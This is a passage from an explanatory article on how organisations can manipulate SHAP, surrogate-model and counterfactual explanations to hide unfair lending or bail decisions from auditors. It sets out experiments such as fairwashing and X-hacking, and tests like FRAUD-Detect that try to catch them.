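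The bank could remove the mismatch by adding high earners. If five sixths of the reference cases had a high income and three quarters lived in marked districts, the average score would be 0.2 again. Income would get −0.50 and the postcode −0.10, and an auditor who checked only the average would find nothing wrong. An auditor who saw the individual scores could still detect the manipulation in this example, because each of the four kinds of applicant has its own score and can be counted. With dozens of inputs, many different people get similar scores, so a list of scores reveals much less about who is in the sample.

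### A reference sample that passes the tests

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, developed a way to choose such a sample. They imagine an auditor who has seen a model's scores for everyone in two groups, such as men and women, and knows that one group does worse. The company replies that its model relies on legitimate facts that differ between the groups. In their simulated example, the job involves carrying heavy objects. Past hiring depended on height and muscle mass, and 73 per cent of the men but only 11 per cent of the women were hired.

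To check the company's claim, the auditor uses SHAP to divide up the gap between the groups. It explains the people in the disadvantaged group, uses the other group as reference data, and averages the results:

$$\Phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{F},\; z \sim \mathcal{B}}\bigl[\phi_i(f, x, z)\bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the disadvantaged group, $\mathcal{B}$ is the reference group, and $\phi_i(f,x,z)$ is the attribution to input $i$ when SHAP compares person $x$ with person $z$. The values $\Phi_i$ add up to the difference between the groups' average scores. If SHAP attributes a large share of this difference to sex, the model is using sex directly.

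For privacy reasons, the two sides agree that the company will hand over only a sample of complete records from each group. The company draws the first sample honestly, but it picks the reference sample so that the sensitive feature gets a small attribution while the sample's scores stay close to those of the whole reference group. Every record in the reference sample is real, and an auditor who runs SHAP on the samples will get the same numbers as the company.

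Laberge and colleagues made 46 attempts on four datasets to change attributions without touching the model. They used tree-based models on all four datasets and neural networks on two. The datasets include Adult Income, which comes from the 1994 US census, and Marketing, which describes customers of a Portuguese bank.

| Dataset | Records | Sensitive feature | Median cut in its attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
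| COMPAS | 6,150 | race | about 90% |
| Marketing | 41,175 | age (30 to 60, or outside that range) | about 90% |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | sex | about 50% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | whether at least 90% of residents are white | about 50% |

The best attempts on the last two datasets also reached about 90 per cent. All these figures are for a group's average attribution, so they don't show how much a bank could change an attribution in a letter to one applicant.

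The auditor used two statistical tests to compare the company's samples with the full list of scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two distributions, and the Wald test compares averages. Together they wrongly flagged an honest company in at most 5 per cent of trials. They consistently failed to detect the manipulated samples, but the company knew the tests and ran them itself before deciding what to send.

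The method was less successful at hiding several related inputs at once. In the Adult Income data, marital status and family relationship also give clues to a person's sex. When Laberge and colleagues tried to shrink the attributions for sex and these two inputs together, two fell considerably and the third stayed about the same or grew slightly. An auditor who checks the protected attribute and its likely stand-ins is therefore harder to fool.

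### How sample size affects detection

The real-data experiments all used samples of 200 records, and Laberge and colleagues did not measure how detection changes with size. The formula for the Wald test shows what to expect:

$$W = \frac{\bar{s} - \mu}{\sigma / \sqrt{M}}$$

The sample contains $M$ records with an average score of $\bar{s}$, while the whole group has an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Because the auditor ran four tests at once, each test needed stronger evidence to flag the sample, and the Wald test did so only if $W$ was above about 2.5 or below −2.5. With 200 records, the sample's average could differ from the group's by up to 0.18 standard deviations without being flagged. With 2,000 records, the limit would be 0.06.

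The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was weaker than it needed to be, because the auditor had every score but compared the company's 200 with only 200 others drawn at random. By the usual approximation, the two distributions then had to differ by about 16 percentage points at some score for the test to flag a difference. Using the full list would have lowered this threshold to about 11 points, and a sample of 2,000 from a much larger group would have lowered it to under 4.

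Larger samples also make it harder to get a convenient result by luck. A company could draw many genuinely random samples and keep the one with the smallest attribution to sex, but attributions from larger samples cluster more closely around the value for the whole group. Laberge and colleagues tried this repeated sampling for as long as their own method took to run, and it reduced the attribution much less.

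But a larger sample does not stop a company from replacing some people with others who have the same scores, because both tests compare only scores. The auditor would have to know how the other inputs are distributed in the whole group to detect this, for instance how many people live in each district. In this scenario the company had kept that information private.

### What the auditor gains by drawing the sample

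If the auditor draws the reference sample at random, the company can no longer choose who is in it. The auditor might not need the whole dataset. It could pick entries at random from the list of scores it already holds, ask for those people's records and run them through the model to check that the scores match. The company could still invent a record with the right score, so the auditor would also need a way to confirm that the records are genuine.

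*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data makes a negligible difference as long as its distribution matches that of the training data, and that the danger lies in skewed or manipulated samples. That is reasonable for large samples, but small ones can differ a good deal by chance. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same decisions five times with the same model, each time using a new sample of 100 reference cases, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. On German Credit, the most important input kept first place in about 96 per cent of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, it did so in only 70 per cent when the model was a neural network, and any two runs disagreed about the top input 43 per cent of the time. Some of this variation may come from another random step in SHAP, which the experiment could not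 fully separate from the choice of reference cases.

An auditor can reduce this noise by using a larger sample or averaging several runs, though both take more computing time. A common shortcut is to summarise the reference data as a set of typical cases. This made repeated runs agree much better, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three inputs still differed from the full-data result by more than the researchers' threshold in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the attributions describe the intended population.

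An organisation that samples at random must still choose which population to sample from. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulate a refused applicant who has recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and is using 53 per cent of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The missed payments are the largest factor when the applicant is compared with a broad sample of people who narrowly passed. When the same model is used to compare the same applicant with people who passed despite payment histories closer to the applicant's, and who use 27 per cent of their revolving credit on average, the largest factor is revolving credit use.

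A US lender could defend more than one comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the official interpretations of Regulation B, which implements the main US law against credit discrimination, describe comparing an applicant either with people at or just above the passing score or with all applicants. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a lender also may not leave out any principal reason for a refusal under these interpretations. But the choice of comparison can change which factors count as principal.

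### One decision, many defensible explanations

An organisation can also change an attribution by choosing a different method. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one model's prediction about whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. They used LIME, two versions of SHAP and a method that derives importance from counterfactuals, and each gave a different answer. One version of SHAP gave a large attribution to age, while the counterfactual method ranked capital gains first. These methods measure different things, as LIME and SHAP did in the loan example, so their disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is broken. Bordt and colleagues object to the organisation deciding which of these things to measure.

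Counterfactuals leave even more choice. For an ordinary model trained on German Credit, which has 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated with a model made of many small decision trees also reversed the decision of a simpler model, logistic regression. A bank's choice between these models therefore also determines which advice it can truthfully give.

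### Putting ages into bands

An organisation can also change an attribution by changing how it records an input. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of Ann, a rejected loan applicant aged 30. The other people in the data are 40, 40 and 50, so her age stands out and SHAP gives it a large attribution. The lender then prepares a new explanation with only two age bands, under 50 and 50 or over. This puts Ann in the same band as the two 40-year-olds. Replacing her age band with theirs changes nothing, so age loses much of its attribution, even though the model still uses exact ages to make decisions.

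The experiments used census data from Virginia to predict people's incomes and whether they had public health insurance. In the first set, the researchers retrained the model on banded ages, and age's rank among the inputs moved by as many as 20 places. Retraining also gave the model less information about age, so this result doesn't isolate the change in the explanation. In the second set, which is closer to Ann's case, the researchers kept the model fixed, changed only the data given to SHAP, and searched for the age bands that made age look least important. These bands usually pushed age further down the ranking than bands of equal width did.

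An auditor could catch some cases of this manipulation by adding up the SHAP attributions and comparing the result with the actual decision. The attributions should add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score, but with altered inputs the total sometimes pointed to the opposite decision. This happened for about 11 per cent of people in the income data with two age bands, and for about 5 per cent with seven.

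The check would be much less useful for race, because merging racial categories produced a mismatch for at most 2 per cent of people. In the health insurance data, putting White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to almost zero. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White was a strong signal on its own and that merging the categories weakened it.

Analysts routinely put ages into bands and merge small categories, so an auditor would struggle to show that an organisation had done it to mislead. The auditor in these experiments also received the data only after the company had prepared it. With the original records, an auditor could run SHAP on exact ages and see how much the banding had changed the attributions.

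### Searching for a convenient model

An organisation that isn't willing to alter a model may still be able to choose a different one. Bordt and colleagues found that the two diabetes models they compared had different SHAP values, although they were about equally accurate, at 71 and 74 per cent, and nobody had built either of them to mislead. They also found that very different models can have similar explanations. On breast cancer data, they trained one model on the real diagnoses and another on random ones. The first was right 96 per cent of the time and the second 36 per cent, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

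*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) describes searching through accurate models until one gives the desired explanation. The name comes from p-hacking, which means trying many statistical analyses and reporting only the one that gives a significant result. Software that automatically builds and compares models makes the search much easier, and each step in building the chosen model can look like a competent analyst's normal decision.

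Researchers trained a standard random forest on each of 23 public datasets and noted which input SHAP ranked first. They then looked for a model that was at least as accurate but no longer had that input in its top three. For about a third of the datasets, an hour of ordinary model-building produced no such model. For another third or so, nearly every model that beat the random forest qualified, so an analyst could have ended up with one by accident. A search aimed at the desired explanation found a suitable model within an hour for 15 datasets. It took less than six minutes for 14 of them, including just over two minutes for one set of credit applications, and 55 minutes for German Credit.

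An input is easier to hide this way when other inputs carry nearly the same information, because a model can rely on those instead and be equally accurate. A model that ignores an input unrelated to all the others loses whatever that input contributed. In a longer search covering the four most important inputs in each dataset, Sharma and colleagues found no suitable model for 20 of the 92 inputs. Protected attributes often have close stand-ins, so they may be among the easier inputs to hide.

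Some of the apparent successes may be noise. Sharma and colleagues calculated SHAP values with only 50 reference cases, half as many as in the experiments where repeated runs often ranked different inputs first. A search through many models will tend to pick out those where the target input looks unimportant by chance. Switching models also changes some decisions, even if overall accuracy stays the same. In the diabetes example, 6 per cent of patients got a different prediction. A bank that switched models would approve some people it would otherwise have refused, and vice versa.

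Sharma and colleagues suggest that an auditor with the data try to detect X-hacking by building many reasonable models and plotting the attributions they produce. If the organisation's figure is far outside the usual range, the auditor has reason to ask how it chose its model, but not proof of manipulation. The range also depends on which models the auditor considers reasonable. The researchers also suggest that analysts commit to a plan before they see any results, as many medical researchers do. They offer no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice.

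### Would a fixed method be enough?

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are unsuitable whenever the organisation has a reason to mislead. In their view, there is no fact about exactly how much each input contributed to a complex model's decision, so even an auditor with full access could not show that the bank's explanation was wrong.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that anyone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model rather than the model. This is truer of LIME than of SHAP. Once someone has chosen the reference data and a method for filling in missing inputs, the model's scores determine its SHAP values exactly. In practice the software estimates these values, but the estimates improve with more computing time.

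In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) also accept that there is no single correct explanation, but they draw a milder conclusion. They trace many disagreements to choices that researchers leave unstated, such as what to compare a case with and what it means for an input to be absent. They think it is usually pointless to ask which of two methods is correct, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind an attribution. A bank could report its choices honestly and still pick the ones that suit it. But if these choices determine the explanation, a regulator could make them in advance.

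For example, a regulator could require every lender to use SHAP on the original, unbanded inputs, with a large reference sample that an auditor draws from the past year's applicants. Anyone with the model and the data could then recompute the explanation and show if a lender had departed from the rule, though the result would still not be the one true explanation. Accounting standards similarly limit which of several reasonable methods a company may use to spread the cost of a machine over its lifetime.

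Such a rule would prevent most of the manipulation described in this section. A bank could no longer pick its reference cases, switch methods, put ages into bands or rerun the software until it got the result it wanted. But it could still choose its model, and if the rule were announced in advance, it would know exactly which explanation to aim for. That would make it easier to X-hack, or to build a model that misleads the explainer, as Xin and colleagues did with partial dependence plots.

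A regulator would also have to decide what the explanation is for. Comparing an applicant with everyone who applied may be best for finding discrimination, while comparing them with people who narrowly passed may be more useful to the applicant. Even an honest reference sample can understate a penalty. If three quarters of the bank's real applicants in the loan example lived in marked districts, a random sample of them would give the postcode an attribution of −0.10, although the bank was penalising those districts exactly as before. Reference data from the whole country would avoid this, but would compare applicants with many people who had never approached the bank.

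To enforce the rule, an auditor would need to query the model and inspect the data. Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor with this access no longer needs explanations, because it can test the model's decisions directly. A refused applicant has no such access, so a fixed method would be more useful to applicants than to auditors, provided that somebody checked that lenders followed it.

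## Can a simple stand-in model make an unfair model look fair?

A surrogate can make an unfair model look fair, because two models can make the same decision about nearly everyone and still differ greatly in how they treat two groups. An organisation can exploit this by picking a fair surrogate from the many that imitate its model about equally well. Aïvodji and colleagues named this practice fairwashing in 2019. The organisation might show the surrogate to an auditor, or to a group of refused applicants who complain together.

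### Agreement on 90 cases out of 100

Their measure of unfairness is the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

$$\Delta = \bigl|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0)\bigr|$$

Here $\hat{y}=1$ is a favourable decision and $s$ is a person's group. The measure does not account for differences between the groups that might justify different rates, so a gap is a reason to investigate a model but does not prove discrimination.

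Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on 100 applicants, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. The model approves 20 people from A (40 per cent) and 10 from B (20 per cent), a gap in approval rates of 20 percentage points. A surrogate refuses five of the A applicants whom the model approved, and approves five of the B applicants whom the model refused. It agrees with the model on the other 90 people, so its fidelity is 90 per cent. But it approves 15 people from each group, so its gap in approval rates is zero.

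Ten disagreements are enough because they all push the gap in the same direction. In general, the surrogate's gap can differ from the model's by as much as

$$\frac{1 - \text{fidelity}}{q}$$

where $q$ is the smaller group's share of all the cases. With two equal groups and a fidelity of 90 per cent, the limit is 20 points. If group B made up only a fifth of the applicants, it would be 50 points. A high fidelity is therefore least informative about small minorities.

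The surrogate in the first section, which approved everybody and had a fidelity of 87.5 per cent, reaches this limit. The bank's own model approves everybody outside the marked districts but only half of the people in them, who make up a quarter of the total, so it has a gap of 50 points, while the surrogate has none. No auditor would accept that surrogate, because the bank obviously refuses some people, but a list of plausible rules would be harder to dismiss.

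### The first experiments

Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on Adult Income and COMPAS. They trained a random forest on part of each dataset and treated the people in another part as those who had complained. A program then produced many short rule lists, favouring those that agreed with the forest and had a small gap. The researchers kept the lists whose gap was at most half the forest's and chose the one that agreed with the forest most often.

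| Dataset | Groups compared | Forest's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | by sex | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| COMPAS | by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

A separate auditing program ranked inputs by their influence on each model. Sex was the second most influential input in the Adult Income forest and the least influential in the surrogate. On COMPAS, race ranked fifth in the forest and thirteenth in the surrogate. The Adult Income surrogate is more convincing, because the COMPAS surrogate gave a different answer from the forest for one defendant in four.

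The researchers also simulated complaints from 2,634 women in Adult Income and 285 Black defendants in COMPAS, all with unfavourable decisions and a noticeable gap among people similar to them. For each person, the program looked for rules that fitted those similar people. When it gave fairness the most weight, it found rules with no gap for every woman and rules with at most half the forest's gap for every defendant. However, the chosen rules only had to match the forest's decision about the person who complained. A rule that refused that person and everyone similar would have met that condition and had no gap, so these success rates don't show that the explanations would have convinced anyone.

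### New people and new models

The chosen surrogates were slightly less faithful for people they had not been fitted to, which suggested that an auditor might expose a surrogate by testing it on new cases. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, using four datasets, four kinds of model and three kinds of surrogate, and repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data. The table gives their results for logistic regression surrogates whose unfairness was at most half the model's.

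| Dataset | Groups compared | Models' demographic parity gap | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | by sex | 0.16 to 0.17 | above 92% |
| Marketing | aged 30 to 60, or not | 0.09 to 0.10 | above 96% |
| COMPAS | by race | 0.24 to 0.28 | above 81% |
| Default Credit (Taiwanese card holders) | by sex | 0.02 to 0.03 | above 90% |

The fidelity figures hold for all four definitions of fairness tested. Requiring the surrogate to be fairer reduced its fidelity only slightly compared with an ordinary surrogate of the same kind. The Default Credit result is weaker evidence than the others because those models had almost no unfairness for a surrogate to hide.

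The balance between fidelity and fairness was about the same for people the surrogates had not been fitted to. Fidelity dropped considerably in only a minority of cases, so an auditor who relied on testing surrogates on new people would miss most of the manipulated ones. Fitting a fair surrogate is the same as training a fair model, except that the surrogate learns to predict the original model's decisions instead of real outcomes. Any technique that helps a fair model stay fair on new people will therefore also help an organisation get a surrogate past this check.

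Organisations update their models often, and an old surrogate might disagree with a new model. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this by comparing surrogates fitted to one model with three other models. In one Adult Income example, a surrogate agreed with the neural network it was fitted to on 95 per cent of cases, and with the other three models on 93 to 95 per cent.

This example is weaker evidence than it looks. Its fairness rule compared how often men and women who earn 50,000 dollars or less were wrongly classed as high earners, and required the two rates to differ by no more than 0.05. The models' difference was only about 0.06, so there was very little unfairness for the surrogate to hide. All four models were also trained on the same data and had similar accuracy, and they probably agreed most of the time. In some other combinations, the surrogates did not transfer at all.

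The 2021 study concludes that neither fidelity nor a change in fidelity is a reliable sign of fairwashing. It proposes calculating the range of gaps among surrogates that reach a given fidelity. This range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which fits the finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult Income. If the range is wide, the gap of any single surrogate is weak evidence about the model. An auditor who has the model's decisions could compute the range and check whether the organisation's surrogate falls at the end that makes the model look fairest. If it does, the auditor would have reason to ask how the organisation chose it, as with the search for convenient models in the previous section.

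### Do people trust a misleading surrogate?

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a misleading surrogate changes what informed readers think of a model. They recruited 47 law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions and asked them which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should or should not use. All the students ruled out race and gender. They most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

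The researchers then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that did the reverse. It used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. The model was itself a readable set of rules. Each of the 41 students in this part of the study saw only one rule set, either the model itself or one of three surrogates, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

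| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | included | left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| A surrogate | included | included | 98.9% | 10% |
| A surrogate | left out | left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| A surrogate | left out | included | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that students who saw the last surrogate were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw the model itself. The ratio is imprecise because each group had only about ten students. The 9.1 per cent who trusted the model after seeing it directly must be a single person, and one more would have halved the ratio. But a difference between roughly one in ten and nine in ten is too large to be an accident. The students' written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the rules, even though the researchers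 had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

A surrogate can leave out race and still reproduce 98 per cent of a race-based model's decisions, because other inputs carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a surrogate can mislead even when it matches every decision the model makes. In their example, a forbidden input and a permitted input always have the same value, so a surrogate that uses the permitted one gives the same answers as a model that uses the forbidden one.

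In the bail study, the surrogate's decisions are almost the same as the model's and only the stated reasons differ, whereas in the work of Aïvodji and colleagues the surrogate's decisions are fairer than the model's. With two groups of equal size, a fidelity of 98.2 per cent means that the gap between the groups' decision rates can change by at most 3.6 percentage points. An auditor who ran the bail surrogate on real cases and compared the groups would therefore still find most of any large gap, but someone who only read its rules would not.

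The six remaining students used an interactive version that let them ask how the model treated defendants of different races or genders. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and the remedy depends on the organisation offering a tool that gives accurate answers to such questions.

An organisation may not even need a surrogate to win unearned trust. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people the decisions of a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. One group saw the candidate's profile, the decision and a note on who had built the model. Another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and details of similar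 candidates. All of this information was true, including the advertised accuracy of 93.7 per cent, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8 per cent of the time.

People who saw everything followed the model in 82.6 per cent of cases, compared with 69.5 per cent in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the group that saw least did. Both groups with extra information rated the model fairer between races, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for the group that saw least. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. Nobody worked out exactly what the model was doing.

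*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) tested explanation charts, including those of LIME and SHAP, on 818 non-experts. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mainly because they noticed the bias. Making the model less biased raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Redesigning the chart so that the same bias was less noticeable raised trust by 0.19 standard deviations, although people understood the model almost as well as before. An organisation that wants trust therefore has some reason to prefer the less revealing chart, but the effect is modest. Removing race from the rules seems to have had a far larger effect on the law students.

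### Why honest surrogates also understate a gap

An auditor who finds that a surrogate is fairer than the model cannot conclude that somebody meant to deceive. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, show that ordinary imprecision has the same effect. They describe a surrogate by two rates for each group. Let $T$ be the share of people approved by the model whom the surrogate also approves, and $F$ the share of people refused by the model whom the surrogate approves. A perfect surrogate has $T=1$ and $F=0$. If both rates are the same in the two groups, then

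$$\Delta_{\text{surrogate}} = \Delta_{\text{model}} \times (T - F)$$

Unless the surrogate is perfect, $T-F$ is less than 1 and the gap shrinks. Suppose an honest surrogate for the earlier bank with 100 applicants gets one in ten wrong among those the model approved, and one in ten among those the model refused, in each group. In group A, it refuses 2 of the 20 people the model approved and approves 3 of the 30 the model refused. In group B, it refuses 1 of 10 and approves 4 of 40. It therefore approves 21 people from A and 13 from B, so the gap falls from 20 points to 16. Its fidelity is 90 per cent, the same as that of the surrogate with no gap.

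Cruder surrogates shrink the gap more. If the 2019 COMPAS surrogate had made errors at equal rates of 25.2 per cent, its gap would have been about 0.084 without any special selection, close to its actual gap of 0.080. The same calculation for Adult Income gives 0.106, well above the actual 0.058, so the Adult Income surrogate is better evidence that an organisation can hide a gap by choosing its surrogate carefully.

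Shamsabadi and colleagues state their theorem more strongly, saying that completely eliminating fairwashing is impossible whenever a model has a demographic parity gap. They assume that the surrogate's gap is never larger than the model's, and their proof that it must be smaller takes the case where $T$ and $F$ are equal across the groups. If the rates differ, the conclusion need not hold, because errors can cancel out. Suppose a surrogate wrongly refuses two people in group A and wrongly approves two others, and in group B wrongly refuses three and wrongly approves three others. It still approves 20 people from A and 10 from B, as the model does, so its gap is the full 20 points.

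A theorem in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) implies that an imperfect surrogate can have the same gap in approval rates between two groups as the model, but only if its average error is the same in both groups. The error is +1 when the surrogate approves someone the model refuses, −1 when it refuses someone the model approves, and 0 when the two agree. The difference between the groups' average errors equals the difference between the surrogate's gap and the model's.

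### Comparing the surrogate's errors between groups

Shamsabadi and colleagues designed a test, FRAUD-Detect, to distinguish deliberate from accidental fairwashing. An organisation that wants to close a gap between groups needs a surrogate that makes different errors in each group, and the test looks for this difference. In the bank example, the surrogate with no gap refuses a quarter of the people in group A whom the model approved, and none of those in group B. The honest surrogate refuses a tenth of the approved people in each group.

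For each group $a$, the auditor lists four rates, $C_a = [T_a,\, F_a,\, 1-F_a,\, 1-T_a]$, and then measures how far apart the two lists are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} C_0[k]\,\ln\frac{C_0[k]}{C_1[k]}$$

Identical lists score zero. If the score is above a chosen alarm level, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed. To calculate the score, the auditor needs the complainants' records, their group membership, the model's decisions about them and the surrogate's outputs. The auditor doesn't need access to the model, so an organisation cannot block the test by keeping the model secret.

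The honest surrogate in the bank example scores zero. The one with no gap has an infinite score because the formula divides by one of its rates in group B, which is zero. Infinite scores can also arise by chance when a group is small. The surrogate whose errors cancelled out scores about 0.12, although it reproduces the gap exactly. The score measures uneven errors, which usually accompany fairwashing but can also occur without it.

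The researchers tested their method on COMPAS, Adult Income and Marketing, with four kinds of model and two kinds of surrogate. The score generally rose as they made the surrogate look fairer. On COMPAS, when decision trees imitated a random forest, halving the surrogate's gap quadrupled the score. The test was much less useful on Marketing, where the average score for decision trees that imitated one of the other models was 0.035 with what the researchers call 5 per cent fairwashing and 0.034 with 50 per cent.

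Surrogates built without any intent to deceive can also match the model better for some groups than for others. Balagopalan and colleagues measured the fidelity of four explanation methods on data about income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending, and found differences of up to 7 per cent between groups. Training the surrogates to treat the groups more evenly reduced these differences but did not remove them. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats a large difference in fidelity between groups as a possible sign of fairwashing, but notes that an imperfect surrogate will always show some difference.

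### What an organisation that knows the test can still do

An organisation that knows the alarm level can look for the fairest surrogate that stays below it. Shamsabadi and colleagues simulated this on COMPAS with a model whose gap was 0.214. With the alarm at 0.2, the organisation could present a surrogate with no gap and escape detection. With a stricter alarm of 0.1, the smallest gap it could present was 0.107, half the model's actual gap.

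A lower alarm level would catch more fairwashing, but it would also lead to more false accusations against organisations. For the same model and kind of surrogate, the average score was already 0.101 at 5 per cent fairwashing, so an alarm at 0.1 would go off for about half of the surrogates with this little fairwashing. Suitable levels also vary between datasets, since scores on Marketing were mostly below 0.06. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would first have to build several honest surrogates to learn what scores are normal for it.

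The results of Shamsabadi and colleagues support the claim that a low alarm level limits how much unfairness an informed organisation can hide. This is narrower than their own claim that the test is robust against such an organisation. Even the narrower claim is uncertain for the Adult Income dataset, because their search did not find the fairest surrogate that could pass the test. A more capable organisation might therefore hide more unfairness than the simulated one did.

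The organisation could also offer a cruder surrogate that is wrong about a quarter of the people in every category. It would halve the gap and score zero, because its error rate would be the same in both groups. The auditor therefore needs to set a minimum fidelity as well as an alarm level. A minimum of 95 per cent would exclude this surrogate, but most short rule lists might also fall short. The COMPAS surrogate from 2019 matched the model in less than 75 per cent of cases.

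Anyone who can run FRAUD-Detect already has the model's decisions and each person's group, so they can calculate the model's own gap directly. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes such a direct check as the usual form of fairness audit, though an organisation can manipulate that too. A surrogate could still help explain where the gap comes from, but the bail study shows that even a very faithful one can give the wrong reasons. People who receive only the surrogate, such as customers, journalists or a single refused applicant, are the most exposed to fairwashing because they have no decisions to compare it with.

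## Can recourse advice look equal while one group gets an easier path?

An organisation can give one group a much easier path to approval while its recourse advice looks equally demanding for everyone. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* with specially trained neural networks. When an auditor ran a standard search for advice, the recommended changes were, on average, about the same size for both groups. When the organisation first slightly altered the favoured group's records, the same search recommended far smaller changes for that group. This works because common search programs stop at the first good answer they reach, which may not be the one that requires the smallest change.

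### How a program searches for advice

Many programs that find counterfactuals for neural networks minimise the objective of Wachter and colleagues from the first section, with certain approval as the desired result:

$$G(x, x') = \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - 1\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $f(x')$ is the probability of a good outcome that the model assigns to the changed record $x'$, and $\lambda$ sets how much approval matters compared with distance. Written out in full, the distance is

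$$d(x, x') = \sum_j \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{\text{MAD}_j}$$

where $\text{MAD}_j$ is the median absolute deviation of input $j$, a measure of how much it normally varies. If half of all applicants have incomes within £8,000 of the median, a rise of £8,000 adds 1 to the recourse cost.

The search usually starts at the applicant's own record. The program finds the small change that would lower $G$ the most, makes it, and repeats until no small change helps. If the model would still refuse the changed record, the program raises $\lambda$ and tries again. Slack and colleagues call this hill-climbing, although the program is looking for a low point. The search stops at the first low point it reaches, even if there is a lower one close to the start in another direction.

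Suppose an applicant wants to repay a loan over 24 months. The model approves terms of up to 12 months and terms of 27 months or more, and its score is lowest at 24.5 months. From 24 months, the score improves as the term gets shorter, so the search shortens it to 12 months. From 25 months, the search would instead lengthen the term to 27 months. That is only three months longer than the applicant wanted, but a search that starts at 24 months never finds it.

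Anyone could spot this problem in a plot of a model with one input, but not in a model with 99 inputs. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) argues that such instability is unfair to individuals if one of two similar people gets advice that is considerably harder to follow.

### An audit that finds equal costs

To check whether a model treats refused people equally, an auditor can compare the average cost of their advice. Slack and colleagues call a model recourse fair if the gap between two groups is small:

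$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in R_1}\bigl[d(x, A(x))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in R_0}\bigl[d(x, A(x))\bigr]\Bigr| \le \tau$$

$R_1$ and $R_0$ are the refused members of the two groups, $A(x)$ is the counterfactual that the search returns for person $x$, and $\tau$ is the largest gap the auditor will accept. The definition includes $A$, so the result depends on the search method as well as the model.

In the scenario of Slack and colleagues, the organisation trains a network for which the ordinary search recommends changes of similar average size to both groups. It also finds a small alteration that, when added to a favoured person's record, makes the search end at a closer answer. In one illustration, the alteration adds half a year to a man's age. The auditor runs the search on the true records and finds little difference between the groups. The organisation, however, secretly alters a favoured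 applicant's record before generating the advice it sends them. That advice requires little change even when measured from the person's true record, and the model would approve anyone who followed it. The other group's advice also works, so no letter contains a false statement.

The main experiments used two datasets, Communities and Crime and German Credit. In Communities and Crime, the "applicants" are communities, a good outcome is a prediction of low violent crime, and the disadvantaged group is communities with a Black majority. In German Credit, the disadvantaged group is women. Slack and colleagues built a separate network to manipulate the results of each of four search methods: Wachter's, a variant that favours changing few inputs, one that steers towards typical approved cases (prototypes), and DiCE, which returns several alternatives. The last column of the table is calculated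 from the average costs.

| Dataset | Search method | Disadvantaged group | Favoured group | Favoured group after the secret change | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 |
| Communities and Crime | Few changes | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 |
| Communities and Crime | Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.7 |
| Communities and Crime | DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 |
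| German Credit | Wachter | 5.65 | 5.08 | 3.16 | 1.6 |
| German Credit | Few changes | 8.35 | 8.59 | 4.12 | 2.1 |
| German Credit | Prototypes | 10.51 | 13.98 | 4.69 | 3.0 |
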